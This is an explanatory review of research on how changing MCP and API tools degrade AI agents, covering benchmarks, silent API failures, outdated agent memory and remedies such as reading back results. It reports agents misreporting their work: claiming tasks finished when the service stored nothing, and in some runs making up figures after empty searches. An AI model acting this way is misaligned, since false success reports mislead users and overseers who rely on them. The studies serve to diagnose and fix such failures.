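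They also traced 515 servers through 9,273 past versions on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of each server's original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. MCP has existed only since November 2024, so these changes took at most about 20 months. These are active projects, averaging 18 versions each, and tools in neglected projects probably change less.

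On npm, developers most often reworded a tool's description or added a tool. On Smithery, changes to parameters were more common. The researchers' suggested explanation is that developers of remote servers avoid replacing whole tools because an agent may be using the server when it changes.

### Edits that make a task harder

To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues needed several versions of the same servers. Many old versions no longer run, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the source code of 123 current servers with 1,272 tools. They gave it 11 kinds of edit based on the histories they had collected, and it applied one in each round:

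- Four edits change whole tools, by adding, replacing, removing or integrating them.
- Four change parameters, by adding optional ones, altering their limits, pruning them or reorganising them.
- Three reword descriptions, either the tool's, its parameters' or both.

Claude had to keep the original functions working. Agents then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, on the servers after three rounds of edits, and on the servers after five. DeepSeek's chat model scored their work from 1 to 10.

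| Model | Original servers | After three edits | After five edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Adding a tool lowered the score most, by 0.96 points on average. Integrating tools lowered it by 0.90 points and rewording a tool's description by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, while replacing tools and pruning parameters raised it slightly. The agents chose unsuitable tools or wrote malformed calls about as often as before, but their planning and reasoning errors each rose by roughly a third.

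One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted the name or code of a station, and the agent searched by city and got every train. An edit added a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up one code for each city, searched only between those two stations, and missed the other trains. Its score fell from 10 to 5, even though its original call would still have worked.

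These agents had never seen the earlier version, and their prompts held the current definitions, so outdated knowledge cannot explain the decline. Part of it may come from how the researchers chose their tasks. They wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that trial runs showed to be solvable, so almost any edit to the tools was likely to make them fit the tasks less well. In a second test, agents attempted 86 tasks using real older versions of 50 servers instead of the current ones. Scores on the older versions were 12.3% lower for GPT-5.4, 11.7% lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% lower for Claude Opus 4.6. Switching to older versions lowered scores about as much as switching to newer ones, which suggests that the loss comes more from the mismatch between tasks and tools than from newer tools being worse. A company that has built its routines around one version of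 a tool would face the same mismatch after an update.

Extra prompting recovered some of the loss. On the most heavily edited servers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 6.24 to 6.60 when it reflected on its work, to 6.52 when it planned ahead and to 6.71 with a memory module. Liu and colleagues report results with these additions only for the edited servers, so some of the gain might also appear on unedited ones.

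### Changes that cause errors

An agent has a much better chance of adapting if the old call fails with an error. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, using questions that need tools to answer. GPT-4 randomly changed the names, parameters and result formats of the tools on the server, but the definitions in the prompt stayed the same. Calls in the old form produced errors, and the error for a withdrawn tool named its replacement.

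The researchers also developed a training method, ToolEVO. The model explores several possible calls at each step, reflects on the errors and, after a call succeeds, writes itself an updated description of the tool. The researchers then trained it on its successful runs. For comparison, they trained the same small model on runs with tools that never changed. The table gives accuracy on the easier questions. The last column uses a set of changes that were not in ToolEVO's training.

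| Model | Tools unchanged | Changes used in ToolEVO's training | Unfamiliar changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on fixed tools | 70.2% | 37.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with ToolEVO | 66.7% | 66.2% | 61.6% |

Training on fixed tools made the small model the best of the four before the tools changed and by far the worst afterwards. The two commercial models, which had no special training, lost only a few points on these questions but 12 to 13 points on the harder ones. Changing a tool's parameters hurt performance more than changing its name, and changing its result format had little effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can easily overlook a changed parameter when the tool's name stays the same.

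Errors do not help every agent. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, built ProEvolve, a system that generates linked versions of an online shop. The shop starts with 51 tools. One step adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. The next adds shortcuts, such as a single tool for a customer's purchase history, and the last withdraws tools. The researchers also generate new tasks to suit each version.

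GPT-5 completed 56% of task steps in the original shop, 77% after the shortcuts and 45% after the withdrawals. Its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 in the original shop to 20.6 after the withdrawals, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Four of the five models did worse after the withdrawals than in the original shop. The tasks also differ between versions, which may explain some of these differences.

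Li and colleagues then gave the agents either full records of their work on earlier versions or summaries of it. Most models made fewer tool calls but completed no more of their tasks, and some completed fewer. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both kinds of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the full records but did worse with the summaries, which the researchers suspect misled it about which tools still existed.

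### Services that accept outdated calls

A change is silent when the service still accepts calls in the old form but no longer does what the caller meant. This can happen because many services ignore input they do not recognise. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by sending altered calls to commercial services from 27 companies.

One service searches for people by job level and company size. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the job level was `vp` and the size was `51,200`. The service also reported success when the researchers wrote these values differently, but the results were wrong. With `vice_president` as the job level, it returned nobody. With `51-200` as the size, it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size given, so it had discarded the size filter.

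Whether a bad value caused an error depended on where the rule was written. When the tool's schema listed the allowed values or limits in a form that software can check, all 111 altered calls produced an error. When only the prose description stated the rule, 44 of 61 failed without an error. In a smaller test, four of five services ignored a parameter that their schema did not mention. An agent that keeps using a renamed field's old name sends this kind of parameter, though five services are too few to estimate how often it would be ignored. Of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, only 15.2% had any constraint that software could check.

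Agents rarely noticed. In 94 runs, an agent's search came back empty. The agent tried a different value in 11 of those runs but never recovered. It told the user that nothing matched in 41% of the 94 runs and made up a figure in 12%. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, whose gateway they used to reach the services. That gateway raised 110 of the 111 errors, so the companies' own services might have caught fewer of those calls.

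### The agent that repeats its old call

Ignored fields are a particular danger to agents that remember what worked before. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, demonstrate this with a small calendar service. An agent schedules an event with Frank and Paul and lists them under `attendees`, as the service requires. The service then renames the field `guests`, and the tool definition in the agent's prompt now lists `guests`. The user asks for an hour-long "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a call like this one, shortened here:

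```json
{
  "name": "calendar_create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Security Review",
    "attendees": ["grace@example.com", "erin@example.com"]
  }
}
```

The service confirms the call but stores an event with no participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event. The same model, given the same request and definition but no earlier task, uses `guests` and succeeds.

The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. Some changes appear in the tool definition: a new field name, a duration in place of an end time, or priorities that run from `p0` to `p3` instead of from `urgent` to `low`. Others change only what a number means, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, and leave the definition the same. Priority numbers are also inconsistent in real services. In the documentation of the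 task manager Todoist and in two MCP servers for it, priority 1 is the highest in some places and priority 4 is the highest in others.

Six models each did the same final tasks under three conditions: with no earlier task, with an earlier task on the current version, and with an earlier task on the other version. The researchers discarded any earlier task that the agent had not completed correctly. The agent always had the current definition and could search the current documentation at any time. Software then checked what the service had stored.

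| What the agent could consult | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Documentation explains the number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Only the documentation lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The tool definition also lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |

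With incomplete documentation, agents without experience had to guess, and they were right when the service matched their assumptions. They succeeded in every run where the service numbered January as month 1, but in only 40% of runs where it was month 0. Valid experience removed the need to guess, while outdated experience made agents confidently wrong. With complete documentation, agents no longer needed experience, but outdated experience still cut their success rate by half or more. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent reported that it had finished the job.

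Experienced agents failed mainly because they stopped checking. When a field appeared only in the documentation, agents without experience always looked it up before writing anything. Experienced agents looked something up in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was valid. One model noticed that the definition no longer listed a field and reasoned: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

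Some agents recovered by reading the stored event or task after writing it. In the runs where the definition showed the current fields, 97 agents made an outdated call and then read back the result, and 94 of them corrected the mistake. Another 184 made an outdated call without reading back the result, and 183 of them failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every write and succeeded every time, while MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded 5% of the time.

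The problem also occurred outside long conversations. In another experiment, the final request depended on the earlier one, for example by asking for "my review panel" again, so the agent needed its memory. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, 27 when the agent had written a memory file, 20 when software retrieved parts of that file, and 30 when the agent had saved a reusable script. Success also fell with more practice on the old version, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

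None of the six models is a flagship from a leading laboratory. Most are small or fast models, and stronger ones may check more often, as Qwen3.8-Flash did. The services were also simple, the agent program was minimal, and every change was silent. Real updates often change several things at once, and one of them may cause an error that alerts the agent. The experiment therefore shows that the failure exists and why it happens, but not how often users encounter it.

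### Change notices in MCP

The most obvious remedy is for the server to notify the application when its tools change. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, now requires an application to request these notices by opening a long-lived connection and naming the types it wants. The server replies with the types it will send, which may not include changes to the tool list. If a server that runs as a local program loses its connection, the application has to subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of the subscription. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that the revision removed the means of redelivering missed messages, so it makes sense for an application to request the whole list again after reconnecting.

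An application that doesn't receive change notices can use the expiry time that now comes with every list. Model Context Protocol's *2549 TTL for list results*, which proposed this time, describes it as an estimate, so a server may change its tools earlier. The default in the protocol's Python library is zero, which means applications should treat the list as out of date immediately. Applications may also ignore the expiry time, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

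Notices take little work to send, but a changed definition then invalidates the cached prompt. A notice also only prompts the application to fetch new definitions, which would not have helped the agents with outdated experience because they already had those definitions. And a server sends no notice if the meaning of a number changes but the definition stays the same.

### Telling the agent, or making it check

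Xu and colleagues tested several additions to the final task, all on agents with outdated experience. Agents with valid experience needed about three model calls per task, a rough measure of the computation used.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task, complete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| New version number and a notice of the update | 50% | not tested | 3.9 |
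| Instruction in the system message to read the documentation first | 29% | not tested | 4.0 |
| Same instruction next to the user's request | 99% | 25% | 3.6 with valid experience |
| Current documentation next to the user's request | 99% | not tested | 2.9 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |

Announcing the update barely helped. An instruction to reread the documentation worked only when it was next to the request. When it was in the system message, agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task but only 4% of the time in the final task. Next to the request, it made every agent search, but this used 40% more input tokens when nothing had changed. The same instruction was nearly useless when the documentation left out the answer.

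Putting the current documentation itself alongside the request took the fewest model calls. But the application has to know which tool the agent will need and pay for the extra text on every request.

Telling the agent to read back the result was the only instruction that helped much in both cases. It more than doubled the number of model calls, to 6.5 with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete. The agent also repairs a mistake only after making it, which is acceptable for a calendar event but not for a payment or an email that has already gone out. This method also requires the service to offer a way to read what it has stored.

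A developer can do part of this work by having every write return the stored record. With this change, agents succeeded 79% of the time instead of 45%, and needed an average of 4.6 model calls. Of the 77 agents that still failed, 59 had received a record that showed the mistake and did nothing about it.

### Versions, strict services and corrected documentation

A developer could also leave the old tool alone and publish the new version under a new name. Old calls would work until the developer withdrew the old tool, then return an error. None of these researchers tested this directly, but the results with ToolEVO suggest that models cope fairly well when an error message names the replacement. But the developer has to maintain two versions for a time, and the model has to choose between two similar tools. Adding a tool was also the most harmful edit in *MCPEvol-Bench*.

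MCP has rules for changes to the protocol itself. Every request states its protocol version, a mismatch produces an error, and a feature marked for removal normally keeps working for at least twelve months. The July revision added no such rules for the tools that servers offer, so a server's developers can still rename a tool's field without warning.

Stricter services would turn many silent changes into errors. In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues tested twelve models on a parameter whose description gave only one example of an accepted value. The models got the value wrong in all 88 attempts. When the schema listed the accepted values, they made no such mistake in 89 attempts. Adding the list takes one line of text, and it also lets software reject a bad value and name the valid ones. Rejecting unknown fields would similarly catch a call that used `attendees` after the change to `guests`,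 although Xu and colleagues did not test this. However, it would also break older programs that send harmless extra fields.

Agents can also correct the documentation themselves. In I-PTC, Mao and colleagues' system adds a sentence or two to a tool's description after agents run into errors with it. In ToolEVO, taking away the model's ability to update its tool descriptions lowered accuracy on unfamiliar changes from 61.6% to 55.4%. Each correction takes an extra model call and makes the definition longer. I-PTC's corrections also depend on errors, so they miss silent changes, which produce none. Corrections can go out of date too. In *Experience Rot*, 60% to 73% of the memory files that agents wrote recorded a field or value that the service had since replaced.

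### Repairs that pass the test and are wrong

Programs that agents write and save also need repair when the software beneath them changes. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database SQLite. For example, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so a program's total may no longer match the one in a company's ledger, even though the program runs without an error under both versions.

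The researchers assembled possible repairs from documented pieces of code and ran them all, so they could count exactly how many wrong ones would pass a given check. When the check used typical inputs, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one input designed from the release note to trigger the change cut this to 6.5%, and only about 1% of correct repairs failed. For the Python change, a typical input might be 1.5 plus 2.5, which gives 4 in both versions. An input that triggers the change is 0.1 added ten times, which gives 1 in the new version and slightly less in the old one.

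GPT-5.6 Luna wrote three such inputs after seeing the release note and the requirements but no repairs, and they cut the share to 7.0%. A further set of wrong repairs was designed to behave like the old program on typical inputs, and 16.8% of these still passed the check with the special input.

In a separate test, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing among pieces of code. The special input cut the share of wrong programs approved from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's figures are uncertain because it wrote few wrong programs, but a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch. The method needs only one more test for each change, but it depends on the developer publishing a note that describes the change.

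### A test over real version histories

Nobody has yet measured what share of real tool changes are silent. *MCPEvol-Bench* counts how often tools change, and *SilentProbe* measures how services react to bad input, but they cover different services. Researchers could measure this share by replaying calls that worked on one version of a server against the next version and comparing what each stored or returned.

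Researchers could then run agents on the same version histories for the equivalent of several months. In one group, each agent would keep its own memory while the researchers replaced the servers, following the order and timing of the developers' releases. Agents in a second group would start every task with no memory, and agents in a third would keep their memories but use servers that never changed. Comparing the groups would separate the harm caused by outdated memories from the difficulty of the new tools. The tasks would have to be solvable on every version, and software would have to check the stored results because the agents' own reports would be unreliable.

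The agents would also have to gain their experience by doing the tasks themselves. Xu and colleagues gave some agents a history the researchers had written, which included a step that read back the result. These agents succeeded 88% of the time after a tool changed, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves. The agents given the written history had copied its checking step along with the call.

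The test should include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both in a minimal agent program and in the products that people use, which may already prompt an agent to check its work. If the strongest models read back their writes as reliably as Qwen3.8-Flash did, current definitions and a way to inspect results may be enough. If they report success as readily as the other five models, services will have to reject outdated calls. Building this test would take a good deal of repair work because many of the old versions no longer run. Liu and colleagues could use only 50 of them.
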